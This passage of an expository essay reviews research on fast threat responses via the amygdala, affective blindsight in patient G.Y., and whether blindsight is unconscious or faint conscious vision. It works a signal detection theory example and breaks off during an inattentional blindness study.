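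But the reversal may have an explanation that does not involve two visual systems. Jeroen Smeets and Eli Brenner have argued that people grasp an object by aiming the finger and thumb at separate points on its edges, without using its size. The opening between finger and thumb follows from those two positions. An illusion can distort a person's judgement of the object's size without distorting the perceived positions of its edges, because perception does not have to be geometrically consistent. On this view, a grip unaffected by the illusion shows that people used different information for judging size and for grasping.

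The volunteers in all these experiments could plainly see the objects they were picking up. If their fingers opened to the right width despite the illusion, some information about the object guided the hand without determining their judgement of its size. That information may still have been conscious, since a person might see exactly where an object's edges are and still misjudge the distance between them.

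## Fast responses to threat and the amygdala

People sometimes jump away from a stick on a path before they realise it is not a snake. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, whose work Watts drew on for the novel, proposed an influential explanation of such reactions. It centres on the amygdala, a group of cell clusters deep in the temporal lobe that helps control defensive responses. Signals about possible danger reach the amygdala directly from the thalamus and by a longer path through the sensory cortex.

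*Wired to Connect* quotes the passage in which LeDoux calls the direct path the "low road" and the longer one the "high road". The low road, which LeDoux called a "quick and dirty processing pathway", is faster but gives the amygdala only a crude representation of the stimulus because it bypasses the cortex.

A diagram in Scientific American (2002) applies the idea to a hiker who comes across a snake. The thalamus sends rough visual information straight to the amygdala, and the body starts to respond. Meanwhile, the visual cortex identifies the object. If it is a snake, a second message makes the heart beat faster and the muscles contract. If it is not, the second message calms the response. According to the caption, these pathways were "generalized from our knowledge of the auditory system".

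### What the rat experiments established

That knowledge came from experiments on fear conditioning. A rat hears a tone and then gets an electric shock to its feet. After a few pairings, and often after just one, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and changes its heart rate and blood pressure.

LeDoux and colleagues looked for the path of the sound by damaging one stage of the hearing system at a time. According to the teaching website The Brain, the sound had to reach the thalamus for conditioning to work, but anatomy manuals of the day showed only one route onward, to the auditory cortex. The team injected tracers that travel along nerve fibres and found four regions below the cortex that also receive fibres from the auditory thalamus. They then destroyed each connection in turn and found that the one to the amygdala was important for conditioning.

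*Emotion Circuits in the Brain* (LeDoux, 2000) describes the rest of the circuit. Sounds reach the lateral nucleus of the amygdala, which passes signals to the central nucleus. The central nucleus controls freezing, heart rate and stress hormones through the brainstem. Either the direct route or the one through the cortex could support conditioning to a simple tone, but more complex patterns of sound seemed to need the cortex.

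So a rat can learn to react to a simple sound without its auditory cortex, but a healthy rat may not normally do so. Grosso (2015) describes a later experiment by Boatman and Kim in which damage to the direct route severely weakened a learned response, while damage to the route through the cortex abolished it. Boatman and Kim concluded that the cortical route is the main one in an intact rat.

### From hearing in rats to sight in people

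Applying the idea to human vision meant assuming that sight is organised like hearing, and that primate brains are organised like rodent brains. Pessoa and Adolphs (2010) question both assumptions in *Emotion processing and the amygdala*.

The hearing system does much more of its work below the cortex than the visual system does. Cells there respond to a sound's pitch, duration and loudness, and to differences between the two ears. By the time a sound reaches the thalamus, the brain has processed it so thoroughly that some researchers compare the auditory cortex with late visual areas rather than V1. The direct auditory route therefore carries fairly refined information, far more than a visual route leaving the thalamus at the same point would.

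Vision also has no known equivalent of the connection LeDoux found. Nobody has documented fibres from the LGN to the amygdala in rodents or primates. Supporters of a visual low road therefore propose a path from the superior colliculus through the pulvinar to the amygdala.

Pessoa and Adolphs object that this path has a gap. The upper, visual layers of the colliculus project to the inferior part of the pulvinar, but the fibres to the amygdala come from the medial part, and the pulvinar is thought to have no long-range internal connections that could join the two. *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* offers a way around the gap, since the upper layers of the colliculus send visual signals to its deeper layers, which do project to the medial pulvinar. Brain scans in people have also traced fibres from the colliculus through the pulvinar to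 the amygdala. The scans make the route anatomically plausible, but they cannot show which signals it carries or whether those signals have already passed through V1.

Researchers still disagree about how well established the subcortical pathways to the amygdala are. Kosteletou-Kassotaki, Cinca-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *A Direct Auditory Subcortical Route to the Amygdala Associated with Fear*, call the visual pathway in humans "well-characterized" but treat the auditory one as unconfirmed. Originally, the auditory route was the secure finding and the visual route was an extrapolation.

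### Guessing emotions in the blind field

Patients with V1 damage provided the most striking evidence for a visual low road. In *Non-conscious recognition of affect in the absence of striate cortex* (1999), de Gelder and colleagues reported that G.Y. could guess the expressions of faces shown in his blind field. According to *The Superior Colliculus and Amygdala Support Evaluation of Face Trait in Blindsight*, he distinguished happy from sad, angry from sad and angry from fearful faces more often than expected by chance. Researchers call this ability affective blindsight.

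In *Differential extrageniculostriate and amygdala responses to presentation of emotional faces* (2001), Morris, DeGelder and colleagues scanned G.Y.'s brain while he looked at a central cross. Photographs of fearful and happy faces appeared for one second on either side, and he had to say whether each face was male or female. Nobody told him the experiment was about emotion. He denied seeing any faces on the blind side, though he sometimes felt that "something happened" there, which makes this type 2 blindsight.

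The amygdala on both sides of his brain responded more to fearful than to happy faces in the blind field. Faces there did not increase activity in V1 or in the fusiform cortex, an area that responded strongly to the faces he could see. When fearful faces appeared in the blind field, activity in the amygdala and the colliculus tended to rise and fall together. With happy faces, activity in one tended to rise as activity in the other fell.

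In a second experiment, the researchers played a burst of loud noise whenever one woman's angry face appeared on G.Y.'s seeing side. They never played it after a man's angry face, or after either face on the blind side. The amygdala and colliculus came to respond more to the woman's face than to the man's, even on the blind side. Learning about a face he could see evidently affected how G.Y.'s brain responded to it when he could not see it.

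His guesses were less consistent. In the first experiment, he judged the sex of the face correctly on 76.5% of trials on the blind side but only 63.5% on the seeing side. In the second, he called the woman's face male on about two-thirds of blind-side trials, and the man's face male on only 43%. He seems to have distinguished the two faces but labelled them the wrong way round. These scores suggest that he processed some information about the faces on his blind side, but they are a poor measure of how much.

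Morris and colleagues interpreted the brain responses as evidence for a route through the colliculus and thalamus. But correlated activity in two areas does not show which one drives the other, or whether a third area drives both. The scanner took 4.3 seconds to cover the brain, far too long to show whether the amygdala responded before the cortex. Signals might also reach G.Y.'s amygdala through parts of the cortex outside V1, because he has unusual connections between the LGN and the motion area.

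Later work extended the finding to other patients. *The Superior Colliculus and Amygdala Support Evaluation of Face Trait in Blindsight* reports that the amygdala responded to the traits of faces shown in patients' blind fields. *Right Hemisphere Dominance for Unconscious Emotionally Salient Stimuli* describes patients who could not guess the emotion of a face in the blind field, or even whether anything was there. Yet they responded faster to an emotional face on the seeing side when a fearful face appeared on the blind side at the same time. Happy and neutral faces on the blind side did not speed their responses.

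Pulvinar damage disrupts this kind of response to fearful faces, according to the title of the study of pulvinar lesions. The pulvinar is therefore an important part of the explanation, but this does not show that the route is subcortical, because the pulvinar exchanges signals with almost the whole cortex. Pessoa and Adolphs think it strengthens and coordinates cortical responses to things that matter to the animal.

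### How quickly does the amygdala respond?

A shortcut should deliver signals early, so researchers have tried to time the amygdala's response. The recordings that Pessoa and Adolphs reviewed in 2010 gave little support to the low road. Cells in the monkey amygdala usually responded to pictures after 100 to 200 ms, and distinguished threatening from other facial expressions after 120 to 250 ms. In most recordings from single cells in people, the first response came at around 200 ms. Areas of the monkey cortex could respond at least as early, with late visual areas responding within 60 to 85 ms and the frontal eye field within 40 to 70 ms.

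In *A fast pathway for fear in human amygdala* (2016), Méndez-Bértolo and colleagues report a much earlier response, recorded with electrodes inside the skull. The amygdala began to respond to fearful faces after 74 ms, well before the researchers found a response to fear in the visual cortex. Neutral faces, happy faces and photographs of emotionally arousing scenes did not produce this early response. It depended on the coarse information (low spatial frequencies) that remains when a picture is blurred. In *Rapid processing of invisible fearful faces in the human amygdala*, Fang and Wang used backward masking to keep volunteers from seeing the faces and still recorded an amygdala response from 88 ms.

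Newer recordings from monkeys also show faster responses than the older ones. In *Rapid processing of threatening faces in the amygdala of nonhuman primates*, a minority of 104 amygdala cells responded differently to different facial expressions 30 to 80 ms after the picture appeared. *Fast Detection of Snakes and Emotional Faces in the Macaque Amygdala* reports that the combined activity of 95 cells could distinguish snakes and emotional faces within 100 ms.

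These results undermine the claim that the amygdala always responds late, but the timings measured in humans vary widely. *A multi-pathway hypothesis for human visual fear signaling* lists studies that place the first effect of a fearful face from 40–140 ms to more than 200 ms. Some of these studies estimated the source of a signal from magnetic fields outside the head, a method that may not reliably detect activity as deep as the amygdala.

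An early response also does not prove that the signal bypassed the cortex. Pessoa and Adolphs cite recordings in which the human visual cortex, probably V1, first responded just under 60 ms after a stimulus appeared, and estimate that each further stage of processing adds about 10 ms. A signal could therefore pass through V1 and perhaps one more area and still reach the amygdala by 74 ms. The visual cortex's later response to fear does not rule this out, because V1 could pass on the features that distinguish a fearful face without responding more strongly to fear.

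### Many routes through the cortex

Pessoa and Adolphs proposed that visual signals spread through the cortex along many parallel paths. Some of these paths skip stages. For example, fibres run from the LGN to areas beyond V1, and from early visual areas straight to late ones. The first wave carries coarse information, and later waves add detail. On this account, the brain can react quickly to a threat without a separate system for doing so, and affective blindsight depends on the paths that avoid V1.

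The amygdala may not be necessary for detecting threats quickly, as shown by S.M., a patient who had completely lost it on both sides of the brain. Researchers showed a face to one of S.M.'s eyes and a flashing pattern to the other, which at first kept the face out of awareness. They then gradually strengthened the face and weakened the pattern. Fearful faces became visible sooner than happy ones, by about the same margin as in seven healthy people. S.M. also picked out fearful faces among other faces at normal speed.

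The evidence on coarse information is mixed too. Recognising fear relies heavily on fine detail, especially around the eyes, and the amygdala receives detailed information from late visual areas. In *Investigating the hemiretinal asymmetry in emotion processing*, scalp recordings showed rapid processing of fearful faces whether the pictures contained coarse or fine detail. Only neutral faces gained an early advantage from coarse detail. This suggests that the brain's rapid response to fear does not depend on a special channel for coarse information, though it does not directly contradict Méndez-Bértolo and colleagues, because the scalp recordings measured mainly cortical activity.

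In *Neural bases of the non-conscious perception of emotional signals* (2010), Tamietto and de Gelder gave subcortical structures a larger role. Replying to critics who shared that view, Pessoa and Adolphs said they favoured "neither a subcorticocentric nor a corticocentric view". They accepted that subcortical structures matter, but thought the functions of these structures made sense only as parts of circuits that include the cortex.

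### Faces in the colliculus

Much of this argument depends on what the colliculus can recognise by itself. *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* raised the objection that identifying real objects requires telling similar things apart and recognising the same thing under different conditions, and that nobody had found a subcortical pathway with these abilities. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, proposed that the monkey colliculus has at least a simple version of these abilities for faces, an inborn detector that responds to the layout of eyes, nose and mouth.

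Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, found that the colliculus distinguishes faces very early. They recorded from 222 cells in two macaques while showing 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects. They matched the categories for contrast, size and level of detail, so that differences in these features could not explain a preference for faces. Sixty milliseconds after a picture appeared, about half the cells distinguished between categories, and almost all of these preferred faces. A computer program could use the cells' activity at that point to tell faces from other things with 80% accuracy. Face-selective areas in the temporal cortex usually take longer, 80 to 100 ms.

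This looked like the rapid detector that the low road requires. But when the researchers silenced the LGN and recorded from 114 cells, the preference for faces disappeared, along with nearly all the cells' other visual responses. In later experiments by the same laboratory, silencing V1 also reduced the colliculus's responses, which suggests that the signals had come through V1.

A simple computer model showed how V1 could supply the necessary information. Its filters, like cells in V1, responded to edges of particular widths and orientations. A program using the filters' output could tell faces from other pictures about 80% of the time, about as often as it could with the colliculus's early activity. A model based on the LGN did much worse. The early preference for faces may therefore need little more than V1's edge detection, with no contribution from the areas that recognise individual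 faces.

In September 2026, Yu, Katz and Krauzlis reported in *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus* that two largely separate groups of collicular cells respond to expressions. One group showed an early preference for threatening faces and the other a later preference for fearful ones. A threatening face signals danger from the individual making it, whereas a fearful face signals danger from something else. Most of the human evidence for a low road comes from fearful faces, for which the collicular preference appeared later.

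If the colliculus gets these signals from V1, it might still pass them to the amygdala through the pulvinar. That route would skip the later visual areas but still depend on V1. It would be consistent with the amygdala's early responses in people with an intact V1, but it could not explain affective blindsight, which must use some other input, perhaps one that grew stronger after V1 was damaged.

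Fast defensive reactions are real, whichever brain pathway produces them, and LeDoux's experiments on rats show that some can occur without the sensory cortex. But researchers have not established that the human midbrain can detect visual threats on its own from retinal signals that have never passed through the cortex.

### Detecting a threat and feeling afraid

LeDoux also changed how he described the circuits he had discovered. In 2000, he already treated the "fear system" as circuits that detect and respond to danger, not as the source of the feeling of fear. He later argued that researchers should stop calling them fear circuits, because the name leads people to confuse detecting and responding to danger with feeling afraid.

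*Understanding Emotions* summarises his later view, in which subcortical circuits that include the amygdala control defensive behaviour and bodily responses without requiring awareness. On this view, fear is the conscious feeling of being in danger, which arises when networks in the prefrontal cortex process information from these and other circuits. A person can also feel afraid of something unlikely ever to happen, when there is no threat for the amygdala to detect.

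*Wired to Connect* notes LeDoux's point that even bacteria react automatically to threats, so a defensive reaction alone is weak evidence of a feeling. This also limits what animal research can show. Nautilus' *Feelings What Are They and How Does the Brain Make Them* explains that the detailed study of brain mechanisms depends on animals, but conscious feelings are very hard to study in them. An experiment that stops a rat from freezing has changed its defensive behaviour, but may not have changed what it feels.

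LeDoux's distinction between detecting a threat and feeling afraid does not depend on his theory of where feelings come from. Someone could accept the distinction and still think the amygdala contributes directly to the feeling of fear.

The distinction does affect how to describe G.Y.'s results. His amygdala responded to fearful faces that he said he could not see, but this does not show that he was unconsciously afraid, or even that his body reacted defensively. Morris and colleagues tried to measure such a reaction by recording changes in the electrical conductance of his skin, but the recording was too noisy to use.

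## Whether blindsight is unconscious vision or faint conscious vision

G.Y. denied seeing the faces that activated his amygdala, but he may have had an experience so faint or strange that he did not count it as seeing. If so, his vision was conscious, and blindsight is a gap between what patients experience and what they are willing to report.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence, separates how much information a person has from how readily they report seeing something. The theory shows that caution in reporting can by itself produce results that look like blindsight. Researchers disagree about whether such caution explains the results of real patients.

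### Sensitivity and criterion

A patient might have to say whether a dim light appeared. Nerve cells in the visual system are active even when there is nothing to see, and their activity varies at random from moment to moment. Researchers call this background activity noise. A light adds more activity on top of the noise. A graph of how often each level of activity occurs would show two bell-shaped curves, one for trials without a light and one further to the right for trials with a light. If the light is dim, the curves overlap, so a middle level of activity could come from either kind of trial.

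The patient therefore needs a criterion, the level of activity at which to start saying yes. A strict criterion produces few false alarms (saying yes to a blank) but also few hits (saying yes to a light). A lenient criterion produces more of both. Changing the criterion changes the patient's answers without moving the curves.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. Its unit is the standard deviation, the usual measure of a bell curve's width. Researchers calculate it from the proportion of target trials and the proportion of blank trials on which the patient says yes:

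d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2% becomes about −2. The same two proportions give the position of the criterion, c:

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

When c is zero, the criterion lies halfway between the peaks. A positive value means the patient leans towards saying no. Both formulas assume the two curves have the same width.

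A forced-choice test can avoid the criterion. Suppose the light appears in one of two intervals and the patient must say which. The patient can pick the interval that produced more activity, without deciding whether either one contained a light. On average, the activity in the two intervals differs by d′. But both intervals contain noise, so this difference varies √2 times as much as the activity in a single interval. The expected proportion of correct choices is therefore Φ(d′/√2), where Φ reverses z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

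A patient who says yes on 20% of target trials and 2% of blank trials has z values of −0.84 and −2.05, so d′ is about 1.21 and c is about 1.45. Dividing 1.21 by √2 gives 0.86, and Φ(0.86) is about 80%. The table compares this patient with someone who has the same sensitivity but a neutral criterion, assuming equal numbers of target and blank trials.

| Criterion | Yes to targets | Yes to blanks | Correct in the yes/no test | Correct in forced choice |
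|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (c = 1.45) | 20% | 2% | 59% | 80% |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 73% | 27% | 73% | 80% |

The strict patient has the same visual information in both tests, but misses four lights out of five when asked about each one and picks the right interval four times out of five. A clinician who used only the yes/no test might wrongly conclude that the patient was almost blind in that place.

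This calculation does not show what the patient experiences, because someone with these scores might have a dim sensation on most target trials or none at all. A mismatch between saying yes and choosing correctly is therefore not enough to show whether the patient's vision is conscious or unconscious.

### How strict is G.Y.'s criterion?

The idea that cautious reporting can be mistaken for unconscious perception is older than the study of blindsight. In 1898, Boris Sidis reported that people who complained they could not see dim or distant stimuli could still guess what they were. He took this as evidence of a hidden second self. Signal detection theorists later proposed more simply that people saw the stimuli weakly and did not trust what they saw. In 1983, John Campion, Richard Latto and Y. M. Smith applied this explanation to blindsight.

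Azzopardi and Cowey tested this in *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998) by measuring G.Y.'s criterion, c. When he had to say whether a target had appeared, c was about 1.87, which is very strict. When he had to choose between two intervals, it was close to zero. If his d′ were 1, a criterion of 1.87 would lead him to say yes to about 9% of targets and 1% of blanks, but he would still choose the right interval 76% of the time. The worked example is therefore fairly realistic for G.Y.

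G.Y. may not be typical of people with V1 damage. Dominic ffytche and Zeki studied three other patients, none of whom showed type 1 blindsight. Two of them almost always reported seeing the stimuli with confidence, and rough estimates put their criteria at only 0.3 and 0.4. Healthy people also tend to be cautious about reporting things they can barely see, and the less sensitive they are, the stricter their criteria tend to be. G.Y.'s criterion is at the extreme end of this pattern.

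### Phillips's case for degraded conscious vision

In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips developed this explanation into a general account. He argues that whenever patients can deliberately choose between stimuli in the blind field, they have some conscious experience of them. This experience, he says, is very poor and unlike ordinary sight, and patients deny it because their criterion is strict. He considers this theory simpler because it needs only one visual signal, which is conscious, and a criterion that can move, while the usual account also needs an unconscious signal.

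If patients are withholding faint experiences, asking a different question should lead them to report some. Stoerig and Erhardt Barth found this with G.Y. in 2001. When told to press a key whenever he saw a small bright light, he pressed almost only for lights near the centre of gaze or along the midline, but when told to press whenever he was aware of something, he responded to them across much of his blind field. An earlier patient, E.Y., seemed completely blind on one side when asked about seeing a light, but had an almost full field when asked about being aware of one.

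Knowing where to expect a target also seems to help. In a 1997 experiment by Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Weiskrantz, a black disc flashed three times in one of two intervals. When G.Y. knew where the disc would appear, he chose the right interval on 97% or 98% of trials at two positions in his blind field. He reported awareness on more than 60% of these trials and said he was "seeing a lot".

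Phillips also predicts that awareness and accuracy will rise and fall together if the criterion stays fixed. Zeki and ffytche asked G.Y. to judge the direction of motion in blocks of 50 trials. In most blocks he either reported some awareness and did well or reported none and performed at chance. But in one cluster of blocks he reported no awareness and still did better than chance. Phillips suggests that G.Y. stopped reporting faint experiences because he had become tired or bored, or was responding to what he thought the experimenters expected. This is possible, but it is an after-the-fact explanation, without an independent measure of G.Y.'s motivation.

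### What patients say it is like

Patients' descriptions give some support to the idea that blindsight involves a strange, impoverished experience. G.Y. compared a moving target to "a black shadow moving on a black background" and to a mouse under a blanket. He told an interviewer that he sometimes noticed movement without any shape, colour, depth or contrast. E.Y. could reach for a light but said, "It looks like nothing at all."

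Some of these descriptions give reason to doubt denials of awareness. When shown faint stimuli, G.Y. once suggested that his awareness score should be "minus one or minus two". Complete unawareness does not come in degrees, so Phillips infers that G.Y. was counting some very dim experiences as unawareness. In another experiment, G.Y. was confident about detecting a flickering pattern but explained, "I imagined flicker, but I didn't actually see flicker." Healthy people sometimes describe words hidden by backward masking similarly, as more like a mental image than something on the screen.

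Tests of what patients can detect suggest why the experience might be so hard to describe. Iona Alexander and Cowey found in 2010 that G.Y. could tell a red patch from a blue one 92% of the time if his eyes were open when it appeared. When he opened them only afterwards, he scored 48%, no better than guessing. Another patient, M.S., could locate shapes with sharp edges but not blurred ones. These patients seem to detect sudden changes and sharp borders, some of which stand out more than others, without seeing colours or objects. G.Y. said that red "produced a stronger feeling" than green.

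Phillips argues that patients have good reasons not to call this seeing. They have no use for it in daily life, and long sessions of apparent guessing may discourage them from searching for faint sensations. G.Y. had thought of himself as blind on one side since he was eight. He read the research about himself, appeared in documentaries and knew scientists whose theories depended on his vision being unconscious. All this could have made him reluctant to say he saw something.

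Kentridge, in *What is it like to have type-2 blindsight?*, draws a different conclusion from much of the same evidence. He points out that D.B. could tell an X from an O but not a triangle pointing up from one pointing down. The two triangles contain lines at the same angles, so D.B. was probably detecting the angles without combining the lines into a shape. G.Y. could adjust a colour in his blind field to match one in his seeing field, but said of the two, "Nothing is the same; I just know I can do this match." Kentridge concludes that if patients do experience what remains of their vision, the experience may be nothing like seeing. He therefore thinks there is no good reason to overrule them when they say it is not visual.

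Whether a patient has a conscious experience is a separate question from whether that experience is visual. A patient with a conscious but non-visual feeling of a sudden change would be right to deny seeing but wrong to report no experience at all. Phillips's argument requires the experience to guide the patient's choices, but not to resemble ordinary sight.

### Graded reports from G.R. and S.L.

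*Seeing without Seeing?* (Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues, 2008) describes G.R., a 31-year-old woman who had lost part of her right visual field after a brain haemorrhage. She seemed to have type 1 blindsight until the researchers let her grade her experience on a four-point scale from "not seen" to "clear image". This scale, known as the Perceptual Awareness Scale, came from the categories that healthy volunteers had chosen to describe their own experiences.

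In a first version of the task, G.R. had to say whether she had seen a figure and then identify it as a triangle, a circle or a square. In the damaged part of her field, she called 7 of 33 figures "seen" and identified 6 of them correctly. She called the other 26 "not seen" but still got 12 right, or 46%, when guessing would give 33%. When she used the four-point scale, she answered correctly more often when she reported a clearer experience, in both the damaged and healthy parts of her field. Her "clear image" reports alone gave almost the same pattern as her earlier "seen" reports. Overgaard and colleagues concluded that she had been saying "seen" only when an image was clear.

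The experiment is too small to settle much. If G.R. had guessed the 26 unseen figures, she would have got 12 or more right about one time in eight, so her blindsight in the first version is uncertain. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* adds that the 33 trials covered 11 positions and three durations. G.R. may have called figures unseen mainly when they were brief or in a worse part of her visual field, which would also have made them harder to identify.

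The same paper repeated the comparison with S.L., using one position, one duration and 320 trials for each feature in the first experiment. When S.L. had to say whether she had perceived or guessed the orientation or colour, she almost always said she had guessed. Yet on those trials she got 57% of the orientations and 60% of the colours right, both significantly above chance. With the four-point scale, she did better than chance only when she reported some experience. Phillips cites this result, which seems to support his view strongly.

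But S.L.'s abilities had also changed between the two experiments. In the first, she beat chance for four of the five features while saying she was guessing. In the second, according to Michel and Lau's *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021), she was at chance in four of the five tasks, although she reported awareness on more than half the trials. At least three of her earlier abilities had therefore disappeared, so the second experiment cannot show that they had depended on faint experiences. The question she was asked had also changed, from whether she had perceived the particular feature to how clear her visual experience was.

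### Awareness of something, but of what?

S.L.'s results illustrate Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau's main objection, that a patient may be conscious that something happened without being conscious of the feature the experimenter is asking about. They accept that many patients have such experiences, especially with fast, high-contrast movement, but deny that a vague sense of an event can explain how a patient tells one event from another. This sense might not even come from vision, since patients could learn to notice their own eye movements when a stimulus appears.

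Phillips has a reasonable answer in some cases. If red gives G.Y. a stronger feeling than green, and he knows the only options are red and green, he can use the strength of the feeling to choose correctly without experiencing redness. This explanation works less well for the direction of a moving spot, because a leftward movement need not feel stronger than a rightward one. G.Y. would need some experience of direction, but he sometimes chose the direction correctly while reporting no experience at all.

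Michel and Lau also question the assumption that a strict criterion affects only what a person chooses to report. Nerve cells that respond to elephants occasionally fire when there is no elephant, but people do not see faint elephants when this happens. Some activity must therefore be too weak to produce any experience. Michel and Lau call the level that activity must reach to produce experience the perceptual criterion, and distinguish it from the response criterion, which determines when a person says yes.

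There is evidence that changes in perception can appear as changes in criterion. In one visual illusion, extra beeps make a single flash look like two. The illusion alters what people see, but it appears in the data largely as a shift in criterion. In a 2019 experiment, researchers changed the activity of V1 cells in mice on some trials. This made the mice more or less ready to respond, with little change in sensitivity. The mice could not predict which trials would be altered, so they could hardly have been changing their strategy.

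After V1 damage, both criteria might be very strict. A patient would then say no because the activity was too weak to produce an experience, even though it was strong enough to guide a forced choice. The formulas for d′ and c cannot distinguish this patient from one who has a faint experience but does not report it.

Phillips prefers a theory with only one kind of criterion because it is simpler. He also points to the effects of changing the question from "see" to "aware". This change seems much more likely to have altered what G.Y. was willing to report than what he experienced. That is a good argument about the particular lights in Stoerig and Barth's test, but it does not show that G.Y. consciously experiences every stimulus he can guess correctly.

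### Still targets and the unsteady criterion

The most important evidence against a simple criterion shift comes from Paul Azzopardi and Cowey, who first reported it in 1997. They tested G.Y. with still black and white stripes at several contrasts, using both yes/no and two-interval forced-choice tests. If a strict criterion had affected only his willingness to say yes, both tests should have given the same d′ after correction for the factor of √2. But his sensitivity was higher in the forced-choice test, a difference that healthy people did not show.

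With still targets, G.Y. could use some information in forced choice that did not seem to affect his yes/no answers. Azzopardi and Cowey found no such difference with moving targets, so a change of criterion could fully explain the gap between his reports and his choices. This is strong evidence for Phillips's view in the case of movement.

Brogaard and Gatzia argue in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception* that forced-choice tests already answer the objection about bias, because a patient's criterion does not affect the results. They are right about measured performance, but Phillips agrees that the patients' sensitivity is real. He argues that bias affects their separate reports of awareness, which a forced-choice test does not measure.

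His own answer starts from a later suggestion by Azzopardi and Cowey. The formula for d′ assumes that a person keeps the same criterion throughout a test. If the criterion shifts from trial to trial, it adds random variation and makes the person seem less sensitive. For example, if the criterion varies as much as the noise does, the measured d′ falls to about 71% of its true value. A shifting criterion affects a yes/no test but not a two-interval test, where the patient picks the stronger signal. There is some evidence that G.Y.'s criterion was unsteady, because his answers to certain stimuli depended on the answers he had just given.

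G.Y.'s criterion was unstable for still targets but not for moving ones, and this difference needs an explanation. Phillips proposes that people steady their criterion by drawing on past experience with similar stimuli. G.Y. has little such experience because he does not rely on his blind field in daily life, except perhaps for moving objects. Michel and Lau reply that nobody has shown that patients make more use of movement than of still objects in the blind field. They suggest that G.Y. could keep a steady criterion for movement because he was sometimes conscious of it, whereas he had no conscious experience of still targets to serve as a reference point. Both sides can therefore accept that the criterion for still targets was unsteady and disagree about whether G.Y. was conscious of them.

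Phillips also questions the factor of √2, which does not always hold in experiments with healthy people. Michel and Lau respond that it did hold for G.Y.'s seeing field and for movement in his blind field. Azzopardi and Cowey had estimated his sensitivity at several levels of response, rather than relying on a single yes/no cut-off. To explain the result, an error in the formula would have to affect only still targets in the blind field.

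*Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* reports the same pattern in monkeys, which were better at locating a target than at indicating whether it was present. The targets were identical in both tests, and the gap did not appear in the normal field, even with barely detectable targets. Theories about blindsight cannot have influenced the monkeys, so G.Y.'s knowledge of the research is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An unsteady criterion could still explain the gap, because it could lower measured sensitivity in the yes/no test for the monkeys as well as for G.Y.

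### Equal accuracy with different awareness

Another way to separate awareness from sensitivity is to make performance equal in two conditions and see whether awareness still differs. In 2011, Navindra Persaud, Lau and colleagues showed G.Y. weaker stimuli in his seeing field, so that he was no more accurate there than in his blind field. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the seeing field and 3% in the blind field. Tiredness and boredom are unlikely to explain this difference, because they would have affected both fields.

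Phillips objects that two people can do equally well at a task by using different information. A colour-blind person can tell that a traffic light means stop from the position of the lit lamp, while someone who cannot recognise shapes can tell from its colour. They are equally accurate but have different experiences. Similarly, G.Y. may have used dim but ordinary sight on one side and a bare sense of change on the other, and described only the first as awareness.

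Healthy people can show a similar gap. In 2006, Lau and Richard Passingham showed volunteers a square or a diamond, followed by a second shape that masked it. Volunteers identified the figure equally well whether the mask came 33 or 104 milliseconds later, but they reported seeing it less often with the shorter delay. Lau and Passingham called this "relative blindsight". Ali Jannati and Vincent Di Lollo later pointed out that the figure and mask merge into a single object with the shorter delay but look separate with the longer one. People can work out the figure from the merged object but may be reluctant to say they saw it, so the gap in their reports may reflect what they take "seeing the figure" to mean.

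Michel and Lau object that no result could count against this reply if researchers can explain every difference in reported awareness by saying that the experiences must have differed. They ask Phillips to identify some other difference in what patients can do with the information. The experiments on edges and sudden changes partly meet this request by showing differences between G.Y.'s two fields. But they do not explain every case in which his awareness changed within the blind field while his accuracy stayed the same. A better test would match performance in the two fields on several tasks at once, such as detecting, locating and identifying the same target.

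### Bets and instructions to avoid the target

Researchers have also tried to measure awareness without asking about it. In 2007, Persaud, Peter McLeod and Cowey had G.Y. bet on his answers. If he knew when he had seen something, he should have placed high bets on his correct answers and low bets on his mistakes. He detected targets correctly on 70% of trials but made the best bet on only 48%.

A cautious person might bet low to avoid losses, even after seeing something. Under the payoffs used, G.Y. could also do best by betting high every time, which requires no insight into individual answers. Phillips concludes that poor betting does not show a lack of awareness, and that perfect betting would not have shown awareness.

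Caution is a less convincing explanation for the 2011 results. Michel and Lau note that G.Y. placed high bets just as often in his blind field as in his seeing field. He evidently knew that he was doing well overall. But his high bets matched his correct answers less closely in the blind field, so he was worse at telling which answers were right. He still had this difficulty after years of taking part in such studies.

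His bets in the blind field still seem to have carried some information about his accuracy, but it is unclear how closely such insight follows experience. A person could see a dim shape and misjudge how reliable it is, or be confident for some other reason. *Deflating inflation* (2019) criticises work by Yoshiaki Ko and Lau on these grounds, arguing that they assumed without showing that criteria and confidence ratings reveal what patients experience. The same objection applies to anyone who treats good betting as proof of consciousness.

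In another test, G.Y. had to name a quadrant of the screen where a striped pattern had not appeared. With high-contrast patterns, he chose the pattern's position 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was asked to find it (64%). The pattern influenced his choices, but he could not use the information to avoid its position. *The nature of blindsight*, a 2022 review, lists this task among the evidence for unconscious vision because patients' responses resemble automatic behaviour.

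Phillips suggests that G.Y. followed a simple rule of choosing the side with the stronger signal and switching only after he definitely saw the pattern. With a strict criterion for seeing, he would almost never switch. The usual account also has difficulty here, because G.Y. was choosing slowly and deliberately. If unconscious information could guide a deliberate choice of one side, it is not obvious why it could not guide a choice of the other.

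### Confident denials in people with normal sight

People without brain damage also fail to report things in plain view when they are concentrating on something else, an effect called inattentional blindness. Researchers have usually believed them when they say they noticed nothing. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, including Phillips, tested whether such reports are accurate in five experiments with more than 25,000 participants.

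In the first experiment, volunteers judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line unexpectedly appeared on one side. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on, 64% of them chose correctly.

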